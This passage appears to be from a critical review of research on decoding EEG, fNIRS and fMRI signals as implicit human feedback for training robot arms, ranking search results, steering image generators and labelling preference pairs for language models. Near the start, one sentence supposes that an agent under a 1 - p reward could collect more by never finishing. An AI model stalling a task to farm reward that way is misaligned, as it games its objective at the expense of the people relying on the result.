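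### Graded rewards for a robot arm

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, argue that a yes-or-no error signal discards information, since a decoder that is 95% sure of an error and one that is 55% sure produce the same penalty. They instead gave the agent a graded reward of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the decoder's estimated probability of an error. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red can and place it on a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. Late in training, the arm never succeeded with only a sparse reward, but succeeded 39% of the time with the graded brain reward and 54% with a detailed hand-written reward. Kim's December 2025 master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the same system. Kim explains that the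 learning algorithm stores past experience, so the agent can reuse each step that carries an EEG label.

The reward $1 - p$ and the later formula $0.5 - p$ differ only by a constant, which does not affect which behaviour is best if all episodes have the same length. The constant matters if an episode ends when the robot succeeds. Under $1 - p$, even a step with a 90% probability of error earns 0.1, so an agent could collect more reward by never finishing.

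In the later experiment, Kim, Shin and Jang varied the weight of the brain signal on a similar task:

| Weight $\alpha$ | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

At a weight of 0.5, the arm did worse than with no brain signal. Kim, Shin and Jang attribute this to amplified noise, which made the arm too cautious. They also report that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but their table shows more collisions at 0.1 and 0.2 than without the signal. The ranking of the weights is uncertain because the standard deviations of the success rates, which range from 0.32 to 0.45, are larger than any gap between rows. In the earlier experiment, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results. Developers would therefore probably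 have to search for a good weight for each task, which takes many training runs and a separate way of measuring success.

A bigger problem is that nobody watched these robots. During training, both experiments replayed public EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a different, real robot make mistakes. The papers don't specify how the system matched a recording to what the simulated arm had just done. If a rule classified the arm's movement as an error or a correct action and selected a recording to match, the feedback came from the rule and the EEG only added realistic noise. If the recordings played in their original order, they had no connection with the arm's behaviour. The results are therefore better evidence about how much decoder noise a learning algorithm tolerates than about whether people's reactions can teach a robot arm. The motivating example was people's preference for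 a robot that keeps its distance from objects, but the evaluation compared the arm with a predefined expert path.

### Blood flow as feedback

The fNIRS work at Tufts University, called NEURO-LOOP, goes further by recording people while they watch the agent. Santaniello and colleagues reported F1 scores of 67% and 46% for decoders trained and tested on the same group of people. Scores were much lower for people the decoders had not been trained on. The table gives their results averaged over the six combinations of task (a robot arm, Lunar Lander or Flappy Bird) and role (watching or steering).

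| Grades of performance | Same group of people | New person | New person after calibration | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Three | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Without calibration, the decoders were no better than guessing on a new person. Santaniello and colleagues report gains of 17% and 41% from calibration, relative to this low starting point. Based on the averages in the table, the gain for two grades is about 13%, or six points of F1. Decoders that estimated the exact size of the agent's error also did well on familiar people but failed on new ones.

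Even the scores for familiar people may be too high. The decoder's 5- to 7-second windows started only 1 to 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If neighbouring windows were split between the training and test sets, some of the test data had also been used in training. Testing on a new person avoids this problem. An earlier report, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), gave 77% for two grades and 72% for three, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on how researchers process and divide the recordings.

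Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used these decoders to train a simulated robot to pick up and place a cube. They fed the recorded steps of 21 participants into the robot's training and let the decoder's output adjust one of three things: the reward, the value estimates, or the priority that decides which past experiences the robot studies most. The adjustment was

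$$n_t = \big(x_t + c_t\,\mu[\hat{y}_t]\big)\,\beta,$$

where $x_t$ is the quantity to adjust, $\hat{y}_t$ is the grade the decoder assigned, $c_t$ is its confidence, $\mu$ is the typical size of that quantity for the grade, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Suppose a value estimate is 3, the typical value of a good action is 2, and the decoder is 70% confident that the action was good. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate rises to 4.4.

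Adjusting the value estimates helped the most, adjusting the priorities helped a little, and adjusting the reward made almost no difference. Santaniello and colleagues suggest this is because value estimates influence the robot's choices most directly. But the robot learns its value estimates from a target of the form $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, so adding 0.5 to the reward gives the same result as adding it to the whole target. The size of the adjustment may explain the difference instead, because $\mu$ is larger for a value estimate, which sums many rewards, than for a single reward. The robot's learning algorithm also treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the cube ended up, so the robot already had plenty of reward to learn from, unlike the arm in Kim, Shin and Lee's experiment, which had almost none.

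To test whether the brain signal caused the gain from adjusting value estimates, Santaniello and colleagues flipped some of the decoder's output at random. The more they flipped, the closer performance fell to the baseline, which is good evidence that the output contained useful information. The signal helped most when introduced at the start of training, helped somewhat when introduced once the robot succeeded 20% of the time, and made no difference when introduced later.

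The useful information may not have been the participants' opinion. In the watching condition, the experimenters forced the agent to choose bad actions about half the time and labelled its behaviour accordingly. For finer grades, they compared each action with the choices of ten near-optimal policies (agents already trained to do the task well). The decoder learned to predict these labels from blood flow. The robot therefore received a noisy copy of software's judgement, and it could have learned from the original labels, which had fewer mistakes. Santaniello and colleagues concede that the labels may not reflect what the participant thought. Someone might dislike a fast, efficient movement that passes close to a glass, and the label would still be "optimal". The experiment could show added information, in the sense defined earlier, only if participants judged the robot themselves and their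 judgements sometimes differed from those of the policies.

### Which action gets the blame

An agent can learn from a penalty only if the penalty is linked to the action that caused it. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. With EEG, experimenters have mostly solved it by slowing the machine down. Iturrate and colleagues left 1.7 to 4 seconds between movements, which gave each brain response time to finish before the next began. Long training is impractical at that pace. Kim, Shin and Lee trained each arm for 150,000 steps, and a person watching one step every 1.5 seconds would need more than 62 hours.

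The delay of 5 to 7 seconds makes the problem harder for fNIRS. If an agent acts twice a second and the signal shows disapproval, the cause could be any of the five actions taken between 5 and 7 seconds earlier. If the agent spreads the penalty evenly, the bad action receives a fifth of it and four harmless actions receive the rest. Over many episodes, the harmless actions also occur in periods without disapproval, so the agent gradually learns which action was bad, but this requires much more data.

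The Tufts experiments avoided most of this difficulty by design. Once an agent began to fail, it kept failing until the episode ended, and every action after that point received the label "bad". A slow signal can detect a long bad stretch but would be much less useful for detecting a single slip in an otherwise good performance. In the 2026 study, Santaniello and colleagues used four-second windows and left handling the delay properly to future work.

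Even EEG responds only after the mistake has happened, which is a serious drawback for a car. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) proposes avoiding both the delay and the need for a person in a headset by training a model to predict the EEG response from an image of the road scene. The predicted response becomes part of the reward. Long training is then practical because nobody has to wear a headset throughout. But like other predicted brain signals, the prediction doesn't show what a particular passenger thinks, and it will miss whatever the original observers failed to notice.

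### Mistakes that nobody notices

A mistake that the observer does not notice produces no error-related potential. The effect on learning is simple to calculate. Let $q$ be the share of mistakes that the observer notices, $h$ the probability that the decoder detects a noticed one, and $f$ the probability of a false alarm. A mistake then leads to a penalty with probability $qh + (1-q)f$, and a correct action with probability $f$. The difference, which is all the agent can learn from, is

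$$q\,(h - f).$$

With $h = 0.73$ and $f = 0.27$, the difference is 0.46 for an observer who notices everything and 0.046 for one who notices a tenth of the mistakes. The noise stays about the same, so the agent needs roughly a hundred times as many examples in the second case. If the observer always misses a certain kind of mistake, $q$ is zero for that kind, and the agent earns the same reward for it as for doing the task correctly, no matter how much data it gets.

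Some errors are harder to detect from brain signals than others, even in a simple maze. Xu and colleagues compared moves into the wrong square with wrong decisions to stay put. Their decoder detected 77% of the wrong moves and 72% of the failures to move, and nine of the ten most easily detected errors were wrong moves. A failure to act seems to evoke a weaker response, although in many jobs it is the more serious mistake. Attention also matters, and Santaniello and colleagues' participants described watching Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird as "boring", even though their sessions lasted only a few minutes.

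In most of these experiments the observer was better at the task than the machine, or at least knew the goal. Some tasks, such as surgery, need an expert observer. *Evaluating robotic actions*, a study of training for robot-assisted surgery, explains that designing and refining rewards for surgical robots relies on physicians, who have little time to label a robot's actions. Recording physicians' brain responses might spare them the labelling, but they could not be replaced by a layperson, who would not react to a badly placed stitch.

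The signal can also be wrong when a machine is more skilled than its observer. Iturrate and colleagues describe error-related potentials as responses to actions that do not match the user's expectations. If a robot takes a strange route to avoid an obstacle that the observer cannot see, the observer may react as if it had made a mistake, which penalizes the agent for a good decision. A chatbot that corrects a widespread misconception could be penalized in the same way. People who give explicit feedback can also mark down a correct answer, but they can check the facts and change the rating, whereas the brain response occurs within half a second.

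Detected errors also become less reliable as the agent improves. When a fifth of the agent's moves are wrong, a decoder with the accuracy above is right about 40% of the times it reports an error. When only 2% are wrong, it is right about 5% of the time, so nearly all the penalties fall on good moves. On average the agent still learns in the right direction, but very slowly.

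## Search engines and image generators steered by brain responses

Search engine researchers look for brain responses showing that a word or result matches what a person is looking for, whereas an error-related potential shows only that something went wrong. Search is well suited to using these responses because search engines already learn from people's reactions, and the reactions they usually record, such as clicks, give incomplete information.

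### Relevance feedback

In relevance feedback, a search engine uses a person's reaction to the first results to improve later ones. Someone who searches for "prophet" may want a film, the prophets of Islam or the general concept. If they mark a page about the film as relevant, the engine can add words from that page to the query or move similar pages up the ranking.

Marking search results as relevant is a burden, so engineers use substitutes. *Relevance Feedback with Brain Signals* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reviews these. One substitute treats the top-ranked results as relevant, which works badly if the first ranking was poor. Another treats clicked results as relevant, but a misleading headline can attract a click, and people sometimes learn what they need from the summary on the results page without clicking.

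### Decoding the relevance of a word

Eugster, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Term-Relevance from Brain Signals*, tested whether EEG could supply the missing reactions. They recorded 40 people and discarded two very noisy recordings. Each person saw a topic followed by single terms, and pressed a key to mark each one as relevant or irrelevant. For the topic of climate change, "snowmelt" was relevant and "hardware synchronization" was not. Half the terms were relevant, so guessing would score 50%. Decoders trained on 37 people and tested on the remaining one were right 54% of the time with all the EEG measures, and 56% with the best combination of them.

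The abstract reports an improvement of up to 17%, which is a relative gain, from 50% to 58.5%, among 25 participants whom the researchers kept because the decoder scored above chance on them. They compare the others to the 15 to 30% of people for whom brain-computer interfaces are known to fail. Luck explains the split between the two groups just as well. Each person contributed only about 32 usable judgements, so chance alone typically moves a score by about 9 percentage points. If the decoder were 54% accurate for everyone, about a third of the participants would still score below 50%, and 12 of the 38 did.

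A more cautious version of the decoder flagged a term only when it was over 99% confident. Of the terms it flagged, 62% were relevant, compared with 54% of all terms in that test. *Brain-Machine Interfaces & Information Retrieval* (2025) credits this work with predicting relevance decisions up to 500 milliseconds before people consciously express them. At these accuracies, most such predictions would be little better than guesses.

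Eugster, Ruotsalo and colleagues later used the decoded words to retrieve documents (*Natural brain-information interfaces*, 2016). They analysed data from 15 people, who each completed eight reading tasks. In each task, the person chose one of two Wikipedia topics, such as atoms or money, and read the first six sentences of both articles, alternating between them. A decoder trained on the person's other tasks estimated the relevance of each word from the EEG recorded 200 to 950 milliseconds after the word appeared. Relevant words produced a more positive voltage than irrelevant ones, most clearly after 500 milliseconds.

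Some words are much more useful to a search engine than others. Engineers measure this with a quantity called tf-idf, which in its usual form is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d) \times \log\frac{N}{n_w},$$

where $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is how often word $w$ occurs in document $d$, $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $n_w$ is the number that contain $w$. In a collection of four million articles, with logarithms to base 10, a word found in 4,000 of them has a second factor of 3, and a word found in all of them has a factor of 0. A response to "nucleus" therefore helps to find articles about atoms, while a response to "the" does not. From the decoded words, the system estimated the person's interest and retrieved new articles from the four million in English Wikipedia.

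The decoder did better than one trained on random labels for 13 of the 15 people, and Eugster and colleagues dropped the other two before testing retrieval. For 10 of the 13, the brain signal led to better articles than random feedback did, according to expert ratings. Random feedback is a weak comparison. The relevant words had a median tf-idf of 5.00, compared with 1.46 for the irrelevant ones, and the brain responds differently to common and uncommon words. A decoder that only distinguished uncommon words like "nucleus" from common ones like "the" could beat random labels without detecting any interest in atoms. A better comparison would have been software that picked out the distinctive words from both articles.

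### Adding a brain score to the ranking

Ye and colleagues' 2023 experiment came closer to ordinary web search. Twenty-one students completed 979 searches using short, broad queries, each with an assigned goal. They saw one result summary at a time and could not click on it for the first two seconds, which kept click-related brain activity out of the recording. After each search, they rated the results from 1 to 4. They viewed 10,670 summaries and clicked on 1,820. The decoder distinguished relevant from irrelevant summaries with an AUC of 0.69, and full pages with 0.70. Each student began with a decoder trained on the other participants and switched to a personal one after 100 rated examples, so people still had to give explicit ratings.

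Ye and colleagues combined three scores for each result $i$:

$$r_i = w_b\, b_i + w_c\, c_i + w_p\, p_i.$$

Here $b_i$ is the decoder's estimate of relevance, $c_i$ is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is a language model's score for how well the text matches the query. The weights that worked best for reordering results the person had already seen were in the ratio 5:2:0, so the text score was not used. One participant was looking for the general concept of a prophet and did not click on a partly relevant page about the miracles of Muhammad, which had a text score of 0.3 and a brain score of 0.6. An irrelevant page, also unclicked, had a text score of 0.6 and a brain score of 0.3. Ranking by clicks and text alone put the irrelevant page higher, and using the brain score reversed the order.

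Nobody has reacted yet to results that they have not seen, so the system scores an unseen result $d$ by its similarity to the seen ones:

$$s(d) = 0.1 \sum_j \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_l e^{r_l}}\, \text{sim}(d_j, d) + 0.9\, \text{sim}(q, d).$$

The sum covers up to ten seen results $d_j$ with the highest combined scores, $q$ is the query, and "sim" is the language model's measure of similarity. The best weights for the brain score, clicks and text score were in the ratio 3:1:1. If they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a clicked result with a brain score of 0.7 and a text score of 0.4 has a combined score of 0.7, and an unclicked result with a brain score of 0.3 and a text score of 0.6 has a combined score of 0.3. The clicked result counts only $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, times as much as the other, and all the feedback together has a weight of one tenth. The brain signal can therefore change the ranking of unseen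 results only slightly.

The table shows ranking quality as NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant of the first ten results are near the top.

| Signals | Results not yet seen | Results already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Text match only | 0.321 | 0.561 |
| Text and brain | 0.337 | 0.697 |
| Text and clicks | 0.369 | 0.716 |
| Text, clicks and brain | 0.375 | 0.769 |

Clicks were more useful than brain signals for ranking both seen and unseen results. Adding brain signals to clicks improved the ranking by 1.5% for unseen results and 7.4% for seen ones. Better rankings of seen results could help the next person with the same goal, but not the person who has just read them.

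The paper's introduction reports a larger gain of 8.8% for unseen results, from 0.385 to 0.418, using a method that chooses new weights for each search. (These scores assume that two row labels in the results table are swapped, as the paper's other figures suggest.) The method requires someone to sort the documents for each query into subtopics beforehand. It also chooses the weights by simulating clicks and brain scores with statistics from the same experiment, so the gain could be smaller with new users and new queries.

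The experiment did not test whether brain feedback helps people find things faster. The students saw results in random order, and Ye and colleagues computed the new rankings afterwards from the stored recordings. Eugster and colleagues' 2016 experiment likewise used a leave-one-task-out design, in which each task was analysed with a decoder trained on the others. Ye and colleagues mention a search system built by Chen and others that runs live with EEG, but its users control it through deliberate commands, so it replaces the keyboard and mouse rather than providing implicit feedback.

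### When clicks are missing or misleading

Ye and colleagues found that the brain signal improved the ranking of unseen results by 3.7% when the person had not yet clicked on anything, which was the case in 51.5% of the situations they examined. It made no significant difference after the first click. Participants rated about 10% of unclicked results as perfectly relevant, and the decoder distinguished relevant from irrelevant unclicked results with an AUC of 0.675.

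Participants gave 21.8% of the pages they clicked on a rating of 1 or 2. The more of these bad clicks a search contained, the more the brain signal improved the ranking of seen results. When Ye and colleagues halved the weight of clicks in searches that included a bad one, NDCG@10 rose from 0.769 to 0.776. A real search engine could not use this rule directly because it would lack the ratings that identify bad clicks.

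Signals that can be recorded without an EEG cap might cover the same cases. Someone who closes a page after a few seconds was probably disappointed by it, and a browser can record how long the page was open. Ye and colleagues compared the brain signal only with clicks and text, so their results do not show how much it would add to reading time or mouse movements.

Ye and colleagues also describe brain signals as unbiased, but their own analysis gives a reason to doubt this. In their model of EEG power, one extra grade of relevance raised power by 0.041, and each step down the list of results lowered it by 0.007. Moving a result six places down therefore lowered power about as much as making it one grade less relevant, even though the order was random. They attribute this to position bias, people's tendency to see results near the top as more relevant, which is also a known problem with clicks.

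EEG has done better when people can recognise the target at a glance. *Exploring EEG for Object Detection and Retrieval* (2015) compared EEG with mouse clicks as feedback in searches for objects in images. The two reached comparable accuracy, especially for people who already knew both the equipment and the image collection. Web pages are harder. *Integrating Neurophysiological Relevance Feedback in Intent Modeling for Information Retrieval*, a 2018 manuscript, notes that earlier experiments limited the number of items on screen or what users could do, to reduce noise.

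### Completing a query from a brain scan

Relevance feedback requires an initial set of search results. In *Query Augmentation by Decoding Semantics from Brain Signals*, Ye, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the query before the first search by decoding its meaning from fMRI. They trained a small network to convert each scan into a vector like those a language model uses to represent words. The language model received these vectors with the query and wrote a continuation, giving extra weight to words that are rare across documents. The search engine then used the longer query. In one example, "The shaking can" became "The shaking can be caused by an earthquake", which moved a passage about earthquakes to the top, above one about a hurricane.

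Ye and colleagues used three public fMRI datasets in which people read short passages or listened to stories, so no participant was actually searching for anything. They cut out fragments of the text to serve as queries and counted the passage each fragment came from as the correct result. They compared the matching scans with two controls, one with no brain data and one with scans chosen at random from the same dataset. The figures are for NDCG over the first 20 results, with a standard keyword-based ranking method.

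| Query | Wikipedia-style passages | Stories, first dataset | Stories, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fragment | 0.664 | 0.326 | 0.434 |
| Continued without brain data | 0.665 | 0.332 | 0.452 |
| Continued with random scans | 0.678 | 0.321 | 0.448 |
| Continued with matching scans | 0.691 | 0.340 | 0.458 |

In the second story dataset, the language model produced three quarters of the gain with no brain data. For the passages, random scans gave about half of the gain. A scan from the wrong moment has no information about the query, but training on it can still teach the system what the texts in the dataset are usually like. Researchers therefore need a control with mismatched recordings, because a comparison with no recordings would have made the brain signal look about twice as useful for the passages.

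The matching scans did better than both controls in every dataset, and their advantage over random scans was larger for vague queries. But these results may partly reflect the timing of the scans. Ye and colleagues used scans from the seconds after each fragment to allow for the delay in blood flow. By then, people listening to a story had heard more of it, so the scans could contain traces of the words that the system was supposed to supply. That wouldn't happen in a real search, because the person typing the query hasn't yet read the page they are looking for.

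### Steering an image generator

*Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* applies similar feedback to a model that makes new images, whereas a search engine can only return existing documents. An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture, and nearby vectors usually give similar pictures. The system shows a person a series of generated images while they have a category in mind, and a decoder estimates from the brain response to each image whether it matches. The system uses these estimates to update a vector that represents the person's intention, and the generator turns this vector into a new image. According to the paper, this was the first use of neural activity to adapt a generative model to produce new information matching a person's intention.

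A simplified example with invented figures shows how an unreliable decoder can still guide an image generator. Suppose a person is thinking of smiling faces, and a quarter of the images show one. The decoder flags 70% of the smiling faces and 30% of the others, so smiling faces make up 44% of the flagged images and 12.5% of the rest. Subtracting the average vector of the unflagged images from that of the flagged ones gives a direction in latent space. If the decoder's errors are random, this direction points, on average, from other faces to smiling faces, but its length is only 31% of the true distance between the two groups' averages. The system can compensate by moving further in that direction, and using more images reduces the remaining noise.

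Systematic errors do more damage here too, because they change the direction. If faces with bright hats also attract attention, the generated face will drift towards bright hats. But the person can look at the finished image and say whether it is what they had in mind, which gives experimenters an explicit check on the whole process. *Brain-supervised image editing* (Davis, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2022), which Ye and colleagues cite in their 2023 paper, describes a related system for personalised image editing. Other researchers optimise an image to produce a chosen pattern of predicted brain activity rather than to match something a person has in mind, as in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*.

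### Relevance is not preference

All the decoders in this section except the fMRI one estimate whether something matches a target. In the typical system described in *Is Neural Activity Detected by ERP-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Task Specific?*, the person silently counts the target items and ignores the rest. Targets evoke a larger P300, a positive voltage that appears about 300 milliseconds or more after the item. The response depends on the item's role in the task, and almost anything can be a target. A moderator looking for abusive posts would respond more strongly to the posts they most want removed, and a witness trying to reconstruct an attacker's face would respond more strongly to images that resemble it. A developer who treated these responses as approval would train a model to produce abusive posts and faces like the attacker's.

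The experimenters also chose most of the targets. Participants in Eugster and colleagues' 2014 study judged terms for assigned topics, and Ye and colleagues gave their students search goals. Participants in the 2016 study chose their topic, but from only two. None of these experiments decoded whether participants liked a text, trusted it or agreed with it. Papers sometimes blur the difference between relevance and preference. Ye and colleagues write that two earlier EEG studies predicted people's preference for images, although the titles of those studies refer to relevance judgement and relevance feedback.

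Relevance still matters for chatbots, because an answer that ignores the question is a bad answer. But both answers in a preference pair are usually on topic. In the earlier example of the nervous presenter, the brisk answer and the warm one are equally relevant. A perfect relevance decoder would give them the same score, so the Bradley-Terry formula would give each a 50% chance of being preferred, whichever one the presenter liked better.

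An experiment could separate relevance from preference by having people search for things they dislike as well as things they like. For example, participants could look for the worst of several chatbot answers in some rounds and the best in others. A decoder that responded to whichever answer they were looking for would be detecting relevance, while one that favoured the best answer in every round would be detecting preference.

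## Preference labels for language models decoded from EEG

To produce preference pairs for a language model, an EEG decoder has to detect which of two texts the reader judged better, not only which is relevant. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, describe their work as the first empirical attempt to align a language model using EEG in place of human labels. They trained a decoder on text and EEG together, used it to label pairs of sentences, and trained a language model on those labels.

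### From reading to a trained model

The recordings come from ZuCo, a public collection that Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018) describe in *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*. Twelve native English speakers wore EEG caps while they read 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time and at their own speed. An eye tracker recorded when they looked at each word, so researchers can match each word to a stretch of EEG. For each word, Harada and Oseki had 840 numbers, the signal strength in eight frequency bands at each of 105 electrodes.

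The sentences already had sentiment labels from an older dataset, with 140 labeled positive and 260 labeled neutral or negative. Harada and Oseki turned these labels into preference pairs by treating every positive sentence as preferred to every neutral or negative one. They split the sentences into ten groups, each with 14 positive sentences and 26 others, and tested the decoder on each group after training it on the other nine. Each test group gives 14 × 26 = 364 pairs, for a total of 3,640.

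The decoder is Llama-3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, altered to output a single score instead of the next word. It receives each word's text and EEG side by side and is trained with the same loss as reward models. To label a new pair, the decoder scores both sentences and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. The table shows how often the decoder chose the positive sentence, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

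| Input to the decoder | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Harada and Oseki then used the labelled pairs to train GPT-2-large, an older 774-million-parameter model, by direct preference optimisation. They tested it on a general prompt for a film review and on the first ten words of 50 neutral and 50 negative review sentences. GPT-4o judged which of two models had written the more positive text, and a sentiment classifier scored each text separately. The model trained on EEG-derived labels wrote more positively than the original model, and its text became more positive as the number of training pairs grew. One prompt was the start of a review's scornful question about whether we really need a 77-minute film to tell us something. The trained model turned it into a question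 about a game, followed by "Absolutely!" and praise for the players.

For the comparison with explicit feedback, Harada and Oseki made 506 pairs from the 47 sentences that the ZuCo readers had rated from 1 to 5. They labelled the pairs in three ways, using the human ratings, the EEG decoder and the text-only decoder. The three resulting models performed about equally well, with the EEG version perhaps slightly ahead.

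### How much the brain signal contributed

The labels describe the sentences, and nobody asked the readers which sentence they preferred. Two of the film-review sentences in ZuCo are "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry" and "Flaccid drama and exasperatingly slow journey". A reader who enjoys sharp criticism may well prefer the second, but the training data would always mark the first as better. Readers also saw the sentences one at a time, without comparing them, and after 47 of them they rated the film based on the sentence. Even these explicit ratings therefore mostly test whether the reader understood the reviewer, and they matched the original sentiment labels 79.5% of the time. Harada and Oseki acknowledge that the mismatch between the reading task and the training task put their method at a disadvantage.

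The experiment doesn't show that EEG reduces the work of labelling, either. The plan was to train the decoder on a small labelled set and apply it to a larger unlabelled one, but in the experiment the decoder learned from 360 labelled sentences and judged only 40.

The strongest evidence for the brain signal is the 3.6-point gain over text alone. Adding EEG removed about a sixth of the text-only decoder's errors with Llama-3-8B and about an eighth with the Instruct version. If the errors fall at random, the larger gain is about 0.08 bits per pair. This does not meet the earlier definition of added information, because it does not account for an explicit answer and because the text-only decoder, trained on only a few hundred sentences, made weak use of the text. Harada and Oseki relied on GPT-4o to judge which of two reviews was more positive, and GPT-4o could have labelled all 3,640 pairs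 from the text. They did not test whether EEG improves on labels of that quality.

Earlier work on the same recordings gives a reason to expect a smaller gain with a better text model. *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* (Hollenstein, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) added EEG to several text models and compared the results with text alone, eye-tracking data and random noise. EEG improved sentiment classification. On the harder task of detecting relations between people, places and organisations, EEG beat the baselines only when combined with the most advanced text representations tested. EEG was most promising when there was little training data, which is also when a text model has the most left to learn.

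The generation results are even weaker evidence about EEG. If the decoders were as accurate on the 506 pairs as on the full set, the text-only decoder mislabelled about 105 of them and the EEG decoder about 87. The EEG decoder's labels would then contain only about 18 fewer errors, so the resulting models would probably not write very differently. Harada and Oseki count 22 positive sentences and 23 others among those with ratings, so the 506 pairs are every combination of the two groups (22 × 23). A test group held only 40 sentences, so many of these pairs must join sentences scored by different decoders. Scores from separately trained decoders are not on the same scale, and Harada and Oseki do not explain how they handled this.

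### Controls for EEG decoders

A noise control replaces the recording with random numbers to check whether a model uses the recording at all. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed why this is necessary in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*. They tested a well-known system that tries to reconstruct whole sentences by feeding ZuCo's word-level EEG to a language model called BART. They trained it on either EEG or random numbers and tested each version on both. They also ran it with and without teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous word before it predicts the next one. That word would never be available in real use. The scores are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of the model's words that also occur in the correct sentence.

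| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

The model did no better with EEG than with random numbers. Teacher forcing roughly tripled the scores and made the system appear to work. Without it, BART often began its output with "He was", whatever the person had been reading. For a sentence about a mediocre film, it wrote that a man was elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946.

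Harada and Oseki's decoder did better with EEG than with noise, a test that BART failed. Both results could be right, since telling praise from criticism takes far less information than reconstructing a sentence. But the comparison with noise exaggerates the benefit of EEG, and the comparison with text alone is fairer. Adding noise lowered the Llama-3-8B decoder's accuracy by 3.9 points, which accounts for about half of the 7.5-point gap between EEG and noise.

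Random numbers also differ from EEG in ways unrelated to opinion. The EEG for each word covers the time the reader spent looking at it, so it may reflect reading speed and which words the reader skipped. A stricter control would use real EEG from the wrong sentence, just as the fMRI search experiment used mismatched scans. The mismatched recording should come from the same person and session. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that two EEG recordings resemble each other mainly because they come from the same person on the same day. Whether the person had the same sentence in mind made only a small further difference.

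They also repeated the noise test on ZuCo with eight models and again found no statistically distinguishable difference between EEG and noise. They attribute this to the dataset, which does not systematically repeat sentences across sessions, and recorded a new one called COFETT. For eight days, participants read sentences word by word and then recalled them silently, and each sentence came up either 4 or 16 times. They measured the correlation between a vector computed from the EEG and a vector for the sentence's meaning, rather than comparing words. One of the better models reached a correlation of 0.17 with EEG and 0.07 with noise. However, each of the eight models has the same noise score on COFETT as on ZuCo, to two decimal places. Scores computed on different sentences would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the noise baseline may not have been run on the new data.

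### Recording people while they judge

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) comes closer to how developers train chatbots, because its 21 participants compared pairs of answers. An EEG cap recorded their brain activity as they judged responses from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Real EEG consistently predicted preferences better than noise did. It was also more informative about human labels than about labels written by an AI model, as one would expect if the signal reflects a person's own judgement. But in an exploratory test, combining EEG with existing reward models did not improve on the reward models alone.

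The response pairs came from *VLFeedback* (2024), a dataset in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, had rated the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. On a sample of 200 pairs, two people agreed on the better answer 76% of the time, and GPT-4V agreed with people equally often. This figure limits what any model can predict from the text and image alone. Suppose all pairs are equally hard and each person gives the common answer with probability $q$. Two people then agree with probability

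$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which equals 0.76 when $q$ is about 0.86. If some pairs are harder than others, the limit is lower. So even a perfect reward model for the average person would mispredict an individual's choice at least 14% of the time. Some of these cases are slips and some are real differences in taste, and a brain recording could help with both. The fusion result does not rule this out, but it gives no evidence that the EEG decoder found such cases.

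*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generation, reported a decoder with higher accuracy but did not test it against the images themselves. The study showed ten people 130 prompts, each with a generated image, and asked whether they were satisfied. The best decoder recovered their answers 80.7% of the time. It used two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, to keep the hand movement out of the recording. The decoder's labels were the participants' own ratings, so this accuracy measures how well it recovers an answer the person was about to give. The researchers also dropped trials in which someone gave the same image two different ratings in a row. This made the labels more reliable but removed the cases where explicit answers are weakest and a brain signal would add the most.

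When the decoder predicted from the EEG that a person was dissatisfied with an image, a language model then criticised the image, rewrote the prompt and had a new image generated. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92%. But the comparison was with the first image, and a critic that can see the image may improve it without EEG. A fair control would have rewritten the prompts after a random signal, or after the person pressed a button. The researchers built the system for people who cannot speak or press buttons, for example because of motor neuron disease. For them, even a decoder that only recovers the explicit answer would be valuable. However, all ten participants were healthy, with a mean age of 21.5.

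### Testing EEG against the explicit answer

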